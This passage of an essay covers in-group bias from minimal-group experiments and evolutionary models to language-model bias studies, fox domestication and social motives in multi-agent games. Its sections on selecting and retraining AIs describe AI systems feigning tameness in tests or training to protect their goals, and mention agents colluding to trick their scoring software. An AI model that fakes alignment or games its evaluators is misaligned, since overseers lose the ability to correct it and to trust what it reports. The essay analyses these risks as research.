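According to Coggle's *Tajfel et al (1971): Minimal group paradigm experiments*, a set of study notes, the first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one Bristol school. They looked at 40 clusters of dots, and the researchers told them that people tend to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots. A second experiment supposedly grouped 48 boys by whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* explains that the researchers actually assigned the groups at random, and that participants didn't know who else was in their group. Each participant then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from a table of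 payoffs.

This table shows three such choices, with invented numbers:

| Choice | Member of own group | Member of other group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 24 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

A boy who cares only about his own group should choose A, and one who wants equality should choose B. Choice C gives his own group 10 fewer points than A but puts it ahead of the other group. If w is 1, the formula gives C the highest value only when v is below about −0.45, which means he must value taking a point from an outsider nearly half as much as giving one to his own group.

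Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* that the boys favoured their own group when they distributed real rewards and penalties. In the second experiment, they were often willing to give their own group less money if that increased its lead over the other group. This could be hostility, but the boys might also have treated the task as a game they wanted their side to win. They also had almost nothing except group membership to base their choices on. Researchers still frequently used the design more than 40 years later, according to Otten, and several have now tried it on language models.

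### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

Fighting for a group is hard to explain by natural selection, because someone who stays home can share in a victory without risking death. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that altruism and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together, though neither would have survived alone. They call the combination parochial altruism.

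They simulated 20 groups of 26 people. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists would fight. Each generation went as follows:

1. Every group met another. If T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, the meeting was hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂.
2. A hostile meeting became a war with probability D, the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore avoided war.
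3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides died. If the side with more fighters won, a share 2.5 × D of the remaining losers died too, and the winners' children took the empty places. Otherwise the war was a draw.
4. If the meeting was peaceful, tolerant people gained from dealing with tolerant people in the other group.
5. Within each group, every altruist paid 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared. People with higher payoffs had more children, and a quarter of the new generation moved to other groups.

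Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant. The probability that their meeting is hostile is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. D is 0.2, so the overall chance of war is 0.76 × 0.2, or about 15%. If the first group wins, half of the second group's survivors die.

The simulated population was usually either peaceful or warlike. When it was peaceful, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. When it was warlike, two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

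In Choi and Bowles's model, a typical fighter would have had more children by becoming tolerant or selfish. Fighters still spread because wars usually happened between unequal groups, so the benefits of winning went mostly to other fighters. Wars killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the estimate they cite for early humans, so the result doesn't depend on unrealistic amounts of killing. But they stress that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. The model shows only that such an instinct could have evolved.

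### How bias could spread without war

In a model that Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published in 2006, agents live on a grid and carry one of four visible tags. Each agent inherits one rule for neighbours with its own tag and another for neighbours with a different tag. In every round:

1. Each agent decides whether to help each of its immediate neighbours. Helping lowers its own chance of reproducing but raises the neighbour's by more.
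2. Agents reproduce into empty places next to them. Their offspring inherit the tag and both rules, apart from occasional mutations.
3. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

The table shows the average share of each strategy in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Same tag | Different tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps | 15% |
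| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps | 2% |

To see why ethnocentric agents do well, suppose that an agent loses 1 unit each time it helps a neighbour, and the neighbour gains 3. The agent has three helpful neighbours with its own tag and one selfish neighbour with a different tag. If it is ethnocentric, it gains 9 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 6. If it is humanitarian, it also helps the selfish neighbour, so its net gain falls to 5 and the selfish neighbour gains 3 without helping back. Ethnocentric agents should therefore spread where they border selfish ones. However, two neighbouring humanitarian groups would do better than two neighbouring ethnocentric groups, because the humanitarian groups would also help each other.

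Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, summarises Hammond and Axelrod as arguing that local interaction lets biased groups sustain cooperation. Later simulations suggest that group tags matter less than they seem to and cooperation survives mainly because offspring live near their parents. If so, much of the apparent loyalty to a tag is help for relatives. CoMSES's *Variations on the Ethnocentrism Model of Hammond and Axelrod* is software for testing versions of the model in which agents recognise kin, have trouble seeing tags or can meet anyone.

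Ethnocentric agents in this model refuse to help outsiders but never attack them. The model can therefore explain favouritism without explaining hostility.

### Tags, neighbours and numbers among digital minds

Many assumptions behind these models would fail for digital minds. On the grid, a selfish agent can get a useful tag only by inheritance or mutation, but a program could immediately copy another's tag and collect help from strangers. A digital signature might prevent this, but it would prove only where an agent came from, not whether the agent would return a favour.

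Neighbours on the grid are also likely to be relatives, so helping them tends to favour an agent's own lineage. This would no longer be true if agents met at random across a network. But a company might keep copies of the same AI working together, and then agents that helped those they worked with would again be helping relatives.

Copying digital minds would have mixed effects in Choi and Bowles's model. The model keeps each group's size fixed unless the group conquers another, so a generous group can't grow just by being productive. But digital minds could multiply whenever their group earned enough to buy more computers, so altruism might spread without war.

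Hostility could also spread faster among AIs than among humans. In the model, large groups and frequent migration make groups more alike and wars less common, but a company could fill an enormous group with identical AI fighters. Human parents with different traits can have children who are altruistic but not hostile, while a copy of an AI with both traits would keep both. An AI fighter with a reliable backup would also risk much less by going to war.

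### What a partial copy would carry over

If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, an AI that copied only the brain's learning subsystem would have no group instinct. It could still learn that group labels predict behaviour. If a rival company's agents broke 30% of their agreements and its own company's agents broke 5%, it should trust its own company's agents more. Unlike a person with an instinctive loyalty, it should revise that trust if the rates changed.

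An AI might also develop a general habit of sorting agents by similarity. It could more easily predict agents similar to itself, such as copies, so it might prefer to work with them. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) describes a test for a related bias in language models, in which an agent chooses between a peer whose assigned persona resembles its own and one whose persona doesn't. A preference for predictable partners would give an AI no reason to want other agents to suffer.

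Hostility would be more likely if engineers copied the brain's proposed friend-or-enemy signal. Its effects would depend on what triggered it:

- If model family was the trigger, the AI might side with related models against people.
- If ownership was the trigger, it would take on its company's rivalries.
- If shared values were the trigger, it could treat a person and an unrelated AI as members of the same group. But values are easy to fake, and the AI might come to hate people who disagreed with it.

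Byrnes suggests that designers could leave out spite by building an AI that never sees anyone as an enemy. Such an AI could still be loyal to its group, and it might even harm outsiders if it valued its friends enough.

### "We" and "they" in language models

Language models learn from people who take sides, though they have no group instinct copied from the brain. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them write sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

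Among the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". In human writing from the web, the figures were 68% and 70%. Models trained to follow instructions or match people's preferences usually showed less bias.

The researchers then trained some of the models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, which raised those models' figures from 86% to 361% for positive sentences and from 83% to 550% for negative ones. When the researchers removed positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" from the training posts, a small model ended up about as biased as before the training, or less so.

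This is strong evidence that models learn group bias from text. But a model that completes "They are" with an insult may only be predicting what people write. It can do that without regarding itself as one of "us" or treating anyone badly.

### A preference for text written by AI

To look for bias in choices, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025, *AI–AI bias*) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The table shows how often models and human judges chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

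| Item | Models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human comparison is weak because it used only 13 judges, six for each kind of item. For films described by GPT-3.5, models and people made almost the same choices (56% and 57%).

Laurito and colleagues interpret the results as possible discrimination against humans. However, Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written each text. The models may have favoured the style of the AI-written texts without identifying them as AI-written.

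*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether models especially liked their own writing. It compared how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose other models' text, adjusting for the fact that some models write more appealing descriptions and some choose AI text more often. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would probably have detected an advantage of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2.

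Żatuchin also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A preference for familiar wording would explain why models from different developers liked the same descriptions. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in the question, but anyone can check his calculations against public data. Other studies he reviews found that models do favour text from their own family, by roughly 3 to 12 points.

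The distinction affects how to reduce the bias. Rewriting every application in the same style should make models' choices fairer if they favour familiar wording. If they favour other AIs as a group, they might still do so whenever they can identify the AI applicants.

### Agents that treat others as outsiders

In other experiments, researchers name the groups explicitly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways to split points between two recipients. When both groups were AIs, the agents favoured their own. When the researchers told them the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were human.

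Wang and colleagues think the models have a learned bias towards their own group and a separate norm that restrains this bias when they deal with people. This explanation fits the results, but every choice that gave one recipient more gave the other less, so the experiment couldn't distinguish favouritism from hostility.

Models might also recognise a famous experiment and act out its expected result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a model showed less favouritism in an altered version of the minimal-group task than in the classic one. It sometimes refused to divide the points, including in 23.8% of trials in one condition when it had no assigned personality.

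The bias also depends heavily on whether giving leaves the agent with less. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, let agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among the 12 models with a large bias in this task, a group label alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points between the two recipients. When agents could keep points for themselves, the gap fell to about 2.

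The agents' choices depended more on what they had seen others do. Chen gave the agents invented records of ten earlier rounds, then measured how many more points they gave to their own group than to the other. A negative number means they favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
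| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

A fixed loyalty to one's own group shouldn't reverse like this. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe. GPT-6 Astra seemed unbiased when groups played live, because it began by splitting points evenly and so saw only even splits. For most models, an outsider's record of generosity also outweighed group membership. The size of these effects varied with the wording of the task, especially for weaker models.

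Chen found little sign of general hostility to outsiders. When another group spent five rounds excluding, blaming and robbing the agents' group, some models favoured their own group more and others less, with no consistent effect overall. But the agents could only give or withhold points. A better test of hostility would let them give up some of their own points to destroy an outsider's when their own group gained nothing.

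Taking sides can make a group work badly even without hostility. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), 9 to 25 agents from several model families had to agree on a leader or vote members out. Agents had no reason to favour their own family, but they formed factions when they could see family labels. The researchers scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In one version of the voting game, the score was 0.76 with true labels, 0.69 with shuffled labels and 0.04 without labels.

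The agents were therefore responding mainly to the labels rather than to similarities in how the models wrote or reasoned. They may have used the labels to reach agreement when no choice was better than another. If so, this worked poorly, because groups with visible labels took 30% more rounds on average and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without them.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from agents while the coordinating system keeps a record. This should work best among agents that have not interacted before. In Chen's experiments, agents that had already played together continued to favour their own group after the labels disappeared, because they remembered which agents had belonged to it. The bias almost vanished when the other agents also had new names.

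## Editing drives on purpose and the comparison with domestication

Hiding group labels can stop an AI from taking sides, but it doesn't change the AI. Engineers could instead try to edit its drives. Animal breeders have done something similar for thousands of years, and the best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959.

### The Siberian foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether breeding animals only for friendliness to people would also produce the floppy ears and patchy coats of many domestic animals. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment, which Lyudmila Trut helped Belyaev run and continued after his death. They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia.

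When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They tested it once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to other pups instead. The researchers repeated the tests every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then put it in one of four classes:

- Class III foxes ran away, or bit people who handled them.
- Class II foxes let people handle them but weren't friendly.
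- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs.

The researchers added the elite class in the sixth generation. By the 1990s, they typically let only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. They didn't train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

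| Generation | Share in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | About 2% |
| 7th | 10% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70% to 80% |

(The figures for the sixth and seventh generations come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, and the rest from Trut.)

After 12 generations, the foxes' resting blood level of corticosteroids (stress hormones) was slightly more than half that of a comparison group, and by 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Ordinary pups began to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but tame pups didn't until nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to get used to people.

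White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits remained rare, ranging from a few foxes per 100 to a few per 10,000.

Fur farms usually get rid of their most aggressive foxes, so in 1970 the researchers began a second line to preserve aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers chose parents by how far away a person was when the fox turned hostile and how intensely it reacted. They also gave newborn pups to other mothers and transplanted embryos, and the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* says these experiments confirmed a genetic basis for both tameness and aggression. Trut estimates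 that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter.

When Trut's team tested the tame fox pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at each other as they competed for a person's attention. An AI selected for friendliness to people might likewise stay hostile to other AIs.

### Neural crest cells and the foxes from Canada

Biologists use the term domestication syndrome for a group of traits that supposedly occur together in domestic animals, such as tameness, floppy ears, patchy coats and short snouts. The most popular explanation involves neural crest cells. As Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, explains, these cells migrate through the early embryo and help form glands, fur, bone and cartilage. The hypothesis goes like this:

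1. Animals with less active adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, are calmer.
2. Breeding the calmest animals favours genes that reduce the number of migrating neural crest cells, because these cells help form the adrenal glands.
3. Fewer cells also reach the skin, ears and face, which causes white patches, floppy ears and shorter snouts.

Trut's findings fit the hypothesis for at least one trait. In foxes with a gene for white patches, the cells that would become pigment cells migrate about two days late.

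But the foxes were less wild than many accounts suggest. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. A fur promoter sent 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928, and in 24 foxes from the experiment, the DNA that passes from mother to offspring all came from Canada. A photograph from 1922 shows the same promoter holding a fox in his arms. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears, so Belyaev's selection can't have created these traits.

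Lord and colleagues propose three tests for whether a trait belongs to the syndrome. It should appear or spread rapidly when selection for tameness begins, it should be more common in the selected animals, and the tamest individuals should be the most likely to have it. None of the fox traits passed all three. The table shows how common four of them were.

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected farm foxes |
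|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The striking differences in white patches and curled tails may have arisen by chance, because small breeding populations can drift apart randomly. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may only show that a fox is pleased to see someone. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the line were more likely to have white patches. In rats bred for tameness, white spots and reduced fear weren't inherited together.

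A later comparison of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports this critique. Tame and unselected farm foxes differed less from each other than either group did from wild foxes, though the samples were small.

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept a smaller syndrome that includes changes in behaviour, body size, brain and colour, but they doubt it has a single cause. In chickens, several domestication traits at first seemed to come from the same places in the genome, but more generations of breeding showed that they came from separate genes close together. Breeders who select for one such gene will often get its neighbours too, even if the genes do unrelated things.

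The dispute continues. *The domestication of the larynx* cites similar results in rats as strong evidence that selecting for tameness changes other traits. Dugatkin says the foxes began as an effectively wild population, but Lord and colleagues' history is more convincing because even Trut says the foxes were already tamer than their wild relatives.

None of this casts doubt on the main result, that selection changed the foxes' temperament within about ten generations, or ten years. Some evidence also comes from outside Siberia. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison in which foxes from a tame line had lower levels of a stress hormone than ordinary Finnish farm foxes, before and after people caught them. Hybrids had levels in between.

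But the change was fast partly because some founders were already friendlier than others. When Belyaev tried to domesticate wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and his team gave up. Selection can quickly make a rare temperament common, but it can do little if no animal has that temperament.

An AI has no neural crest, but editing one of its drives could still change other traits, either because they share a mechanism or because they happen to occur in the same copy. In Byrnes's proposed circuit, compassion and spite share a mechanism. Suppose engineers make an AI less spiteful by reducing how important other people seem to it, from 3 to 1. Its pleasure at a rival's unhappiness falls from 6 to 2, but so does its distress at a friendly boss's unhappiness. Traits can also be linked by chance. Engineers might choose the most docile of 1,000 versions and copy it a million times. If that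 version also happened to be bad at arithmetic, for reasons unrelated to its docility, all the copies would be too.

Engineers could use Lord and colleagues' third test to check whether docility and reduced compassion share a mechanism. If the more docile versions are consistently less compassionate, the traits probably do. If only the chosen version is less compassionate, it may be a coincidence.

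### Selecting, retraining and changing the reward

Engineers who want a tamer AI could select the best-behaved versions, retrain one they already have or rewrite its reward function.

| Method | What the editor observes | What may change unnoticed | Could the AI feign tameness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting copies | Behaviour in tests | Any other trait of the chosen copy | Yes, and the editor would then copy the pretence |
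| Retraining | Behaviour during training | Related traits, and skill at hiding motives | Yes, and this could protect its old goals |
| Changing the reward function | The new reward rule, then behaviour | Goals it learns later from the new reward | Yes, but only to hide that the edit had failed |

Selection requires the least understanding of how drives work. The fox breeders didn't know which genes they were changing, and engineers wouldn't have to know how an AI's drives worked. However, exact copies of an AI would all be equally tame, so engineers would first have to vary them, for example by changing their settings at random or giving them different experiences.

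They also wouldn't know why a version passed. An AI that never complains may be content, may fail to notice problems or may have learned to keep quiet. A fox presumably didn't know that licking someone's hand would affect whether it could breed, but an AI could work out that its behavior affects whether it passes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions are truly docile, and 20% of the other 900 realise they are in a test and behave well until it is over. The 100 docile versions and 180 pretenders pass, so 64% of those selected are pretending. Repeating the same test won't remove them. If the test looks so much like ordinary work that only 2% of the 900 recognise it, 18 pretenders will pass, about 15% of those selected.

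Retraining has a similar weakness. If sincere and feigned obedience look identical, they earn the same reward, so training does not directly favour sincerity. An AI that wants to keep its present goals also has a reason to behave well during training, because its trainers will see less to correct. This requires it to recognise training, but some language models already recognise tests, as the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

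Retraining can also change more than the trainers intended, as when training a model to write insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. But retraining keeps the AI's memories and skills, and it doesn't require trainers to make and discard hundreds of versions.

An engineer who changes the reward function knows exactly which rule has changed. For example, the engineer could delete the reward for an enemy's suffering, which Byrnes would leave out. The AI couldn't prevent this edit by acting tame, because the engineer can make it without judging the AI's behaviour.

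However, the AI's existing goals could outlast the edit. An AI that had spent years enjoying its rivals' failures would still expect to enjoy the next one. If it kept learning, it would find that they no longer felt good, and the desire should fade. But an AI that understood this might avoid the experiences that would change it, while behaving well enough to convince the engineer that the edit had worked.

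Changing the reward before the AI has learned anything avoids this problem, since there are no old goals to protect. This seems to be the best option for a brain-like AI built from scratch, provided engineers can work out what reward to write. It isn't available for an emulation, which starts with an adult's goals and reward circuits that nobody fully understands. Its owners would probably have to rely on selection and retraining, which are easier to get around by deception.

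### Breeding docile workers by copying

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes training one emulation to do a job and copying it a million times. Shulman explains how an employer could choose which one to copy by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, starting the next round from the best performers and deleting the rest. He thinks similar methods could produce workers with "trusted motivations". The employer would save one version of a worker, then test its copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly.

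A standard formula from animal breeding shows why this selection could be much stronger than the fox breeders':

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents score above the average, h² is the share of that advantage they pass on, and R is the improvement in the next generation. With Trut's 35% for h², parents that are 10 points tamer than average should have pups that are about 3.5 points tamer than average. A copy of a worker also keeps everything the original has learned, so h² would be close to 1, apart from luck on the day of the test. If the original scored 10 points more docile than average, its copies should be almost 10 points more docile too.

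An employer could also select much more strictly than a fox breeder. If docility follows a bell curve, the top 5% of candidates average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the most docile of a million is about 4.9 above it. Copying a program might take minutes, compared with a year for a generation of foxes.

The employer would be selecting for high test scores, though, rather than docility itself. The top scorer among a million candidates might be one that had worked out what the examiners wanted. Inspecting an emulation's software would help only if someone could recognise a hidden motive in it.

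Even a truly docile worker might change after being copied. Shulman suggests that copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, so that fresh copies of the tested version could replace them before their values changed. This would work for an hour's typing but not for a long research project, where a worker has to remember what it has learned.

Shulman expects competition to make such methods common. If employers keep copying workers until wages barely cover the cost of running them, even a small productivity advantage could let one lineage outbid the others for computers. He also warns that competition could spread changes that make workers more productive but more likely to go insane or develop different values. He thinks careful selection could instead help make early emulations benevolent.

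Hanson is less convinced in the Overcoming Bias post about Shulman's paper. He expects some selection for people and emulations who peacefully accept the deals on offer, but thinks it would probably be much too weak to produce loyal devotion. He also argues that once a society has property rights, applying them among copies of the same person would probably cost much less than making the copies share values.

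The disagreement resembles the difference between Class II foxes, which tolerate people, and elite foxes, which are devoted to them. Siberian researchers got mostly elite foxes by selecting for friendliness for decades. An employer would do the same only if devoted workers were worth considerably more than tolerant ones. That might be true for work that is hard to supervise, but tolerance would probably be enough for routine work.

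### Creating minds that want to serve

Suppose a company designs an AI that wants only to process insurance claims and is delighted to work without pay. One might object that the company has exploited the AI by arranging its consent in advance. The AI's agreement is weak evidence that the deal is fair, because the company chose the AI's desires for the company's benefit.

A defender could reply that the company wrongs no one by creating an AI whose desires are satisfied. Before it built the AI, there was nobody whose wishes it could override. Now the AI has exactly what it wants, and holidays would make its life worse. Parents also influence what their children will want, and nobody thinks this always wrongs the children.

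Many people would still be horrified by a company that bred human beings who loved unpaid work. The defender can answer that the bred humans would have other needs, such as rest, friendship and respect, which the work would frustrate, and that a partly brain-inspired AI might not have those needs. Whether this answer succeeds depends partly on which drives the designers kept. If the claims-processing AI also had a strong curiosity drive, it would soon learn all it could from insurance forms and might spend the rest of its existence bored.

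The reply is also weaker if the company changes an AI that already exists. An emulation that hates processing claims has wishes of its own, and retraining it to love the work overrides them, however happy it is afterwards.

Even if the workers are content, making them that way might be wrong for another reason. A company that can make its workers content with any conditions has little reason to improve them. The tame foxes raise a similar problem. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that foxes bred to be less fearful seem to cope better with people on fur farms. Trut reports that her team sold some of its foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders because animal-rights groups had pressed the breeders to develop animals that didn't suffer stress in captivity. A calm fox in a cage is better off than a terrified one, but the breeder still kills it for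 its fur, and its calmness makes the farm easier to defend.

If the company finds its willing workers by selection, the rejected versions matter too. Trut's team used to cover most of its costs by selling the pelts of foxes it had culled from the breeding herd. In the example with 1,000 versions, the company would delete 720 that failed the test. Some of them may have wanted to go on living, so the defender can't say everyone's desires were satisfied.

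The 180 pretenders are also a problem for the reply, because they don't want to serve. The company could offer each worker a different job or the chance to stop. A worker that loved processing claims would refuse, but so would a pretender that expected the company to delete anyone who accepted.

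## How the drives combine in a population of such minds

A drive that causes no trouble in one AI may cause a lot of trouble in a population of a million. An AI that works alone can want to come first without harming anyone. But if two AIs that share a data centre both want to come first, they can't both succeed, and each might refuse the other help that it could easily give.

### Concern and rivalry in the prisoner's dilemma

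The prisoner's dilemma, the game that Segal and Hershberger used to study twins, can show how concern for others and rivalry combine. Two minds choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score points as follows:

| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 3, it gets 3 | You get 0, it gets 5 |
| Defect | You get 5, it gets 0 | You both get 1 |

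A mind that wants only its own points should defect, but two such minds get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

People don't always play this way. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, draw on a theory from social psychology in which people choose according to how they personally value each outcome, including what it gives the other player. Suppose each mind values an outcome like this:

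U = x + a × y + b × (x − y)

Here x is its own score, y is the other's score, a is its concern for the other, and b is how much it enjoys being ahead. We can work out how much a point for the other is worth to it, compared with a point for itself:

k = (a − b) / (1 + b)

If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3k and defecting is worth 5, so the mind should cooperate only if k is at least 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5k and defecting is worth 1 + k, so the threshold is 1/4. Cooperating is therefore the best choice in both cases only if k is at least 2/3.

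A mind with a = 0.8 and no rivalry (b = 0) passes this test. If b rises to 0.1, k falls to about 0.64 and the mind fails. A mind that cares about its copy as much as about itself (a = 1) passes as long as b is below 0.2, where the two choices tie.

When k is between 1/4 and 2/3, the mind should do the opposite of what the other does. It would rather get nothing while a defector gets 5 points than have both get 1, but it would also rather get 5 points while a cooperator gets nothing than have both get 3. Moderate concern for the other might therefore fail to produce cooperation, because two such minds can easily settle into one always exploiting the other.

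Concern can also be negative. A mind with a = −0.5 toward outsiders and no rivalry will defect against them, but so will an indifferent mind. The two behave differently when they can give up 1 point to destroy d of an outsider's points, which is worthwhile if −k × d is greater than 1. If d is 3, the hostile mind will do it and the indifferent one won't. A mind with no concern for the outsider and slight rivalry (a = 0, b = 0.1) won't do it when d is 3 but will when d is 50, so even slight rivalry is dangerous when a mind can do a lot of harm at little loss to itself.

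### What the model leaves out

If the two minds play repeatedly instead of only once, they can cooperate even if both are selfish, provided each would stop cooperating for good after a betrayal. A mind that defects gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Cooperation can collapse if both know which round is the last.

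Language models show some signs of this. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated when the researchers made its opponent betray it, then cooperated again after the opponent made a conciliatory move. The agent's concern for its opponent, which the researchers inferred from its moves, faded as the game neared its end. Its cooperation therefore looks more like a means to an end than a sign of affection.

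AI agents may not need built-in social instincts to coordinate on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the August 2026 finding by METR and Redwood Research that OpenAI's agents worked together for days to trick the software that scored them.

The model also assumes that each mind knows the other's motives. A mind with k = 0.5 should cooperate if it thinks the other has less than a two-thirds chance of cooperating, and defect otherwise, so it would treat a partner worse after hearing that the partner was kind. Copies have an advantage here because they know each other's motives well, at least at first.

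### Experiments with guilt and envy

Researchers have tested social motives in more complicated games by adding them to the rewards of learning agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put groups of five agents into two games where they collected apples worth 1 point each:

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean up waste.
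- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare.

In both games, an agent could also pay 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Ordinary agents failed to cooperate well in either game. Hughes and colleagues gave others a dislike of inequality, which in a group of five works like this:

U = r − (α/4) × (total by which others are ahead) − (β/4) × (total by which others are behind)

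Here r is the agent's own reward, α is the strength of its envy and β is the strength of its guilt. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one agent has recently earned 10 points and the other four have earned 4 each, guilt lowers the leader's reward by only 0.3, while envy lowers each of the others' rewards by 7.5.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned and the group collected far more apples. But most of the group needed the guilt drive, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, since fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean.

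In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to save the orchard, because it fined the agents that took too many apples. But the group lost a huge number of points to these fines. In a separate test, envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples even though they gained none.

Hughes and colleagues think these feelings help because they come soon after the action. An agent may take a long time to learn that overharvesting ruins the orchard, but it feels guilty or gets a fine almost immediately. When the researchers delayed the feelings, the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that guilt and envy can make cooperation easier to learn, though which feeling helps depends on the game. A designer who included only guilt because it seems nicer than envy would have solved Cleanup but made little difference in Harvest.

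### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a motive that doesn't mention anyone's welfare. Their agents got a reward for changing what other agents did. To calculate it, an agent considers what it could have done instead and how the other would have reacted:

influence = Σ q × log(q/p)

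Here q is the probability of each action the other agent might take, given what the first agent did, and p is that probability averaged over the actions the first agent could have taken. If the other agent turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after seeing what the first agent did, the first agent's influence is about 0.53 bits. This influence is a social version of the empowerment that Cannell emphasises.

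The table shows the total reward that groups of five earned in versions of the same two games.

| Motive | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Dislike of inequality (from Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from the agent's own model of others | 392 | 588 |

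Agents with any kind of influence reward scored higher than agents with no social reward, but no kind outscored dislike of inequality in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found. In Harvest, they excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the others then did unusually well without learning to cooperate.

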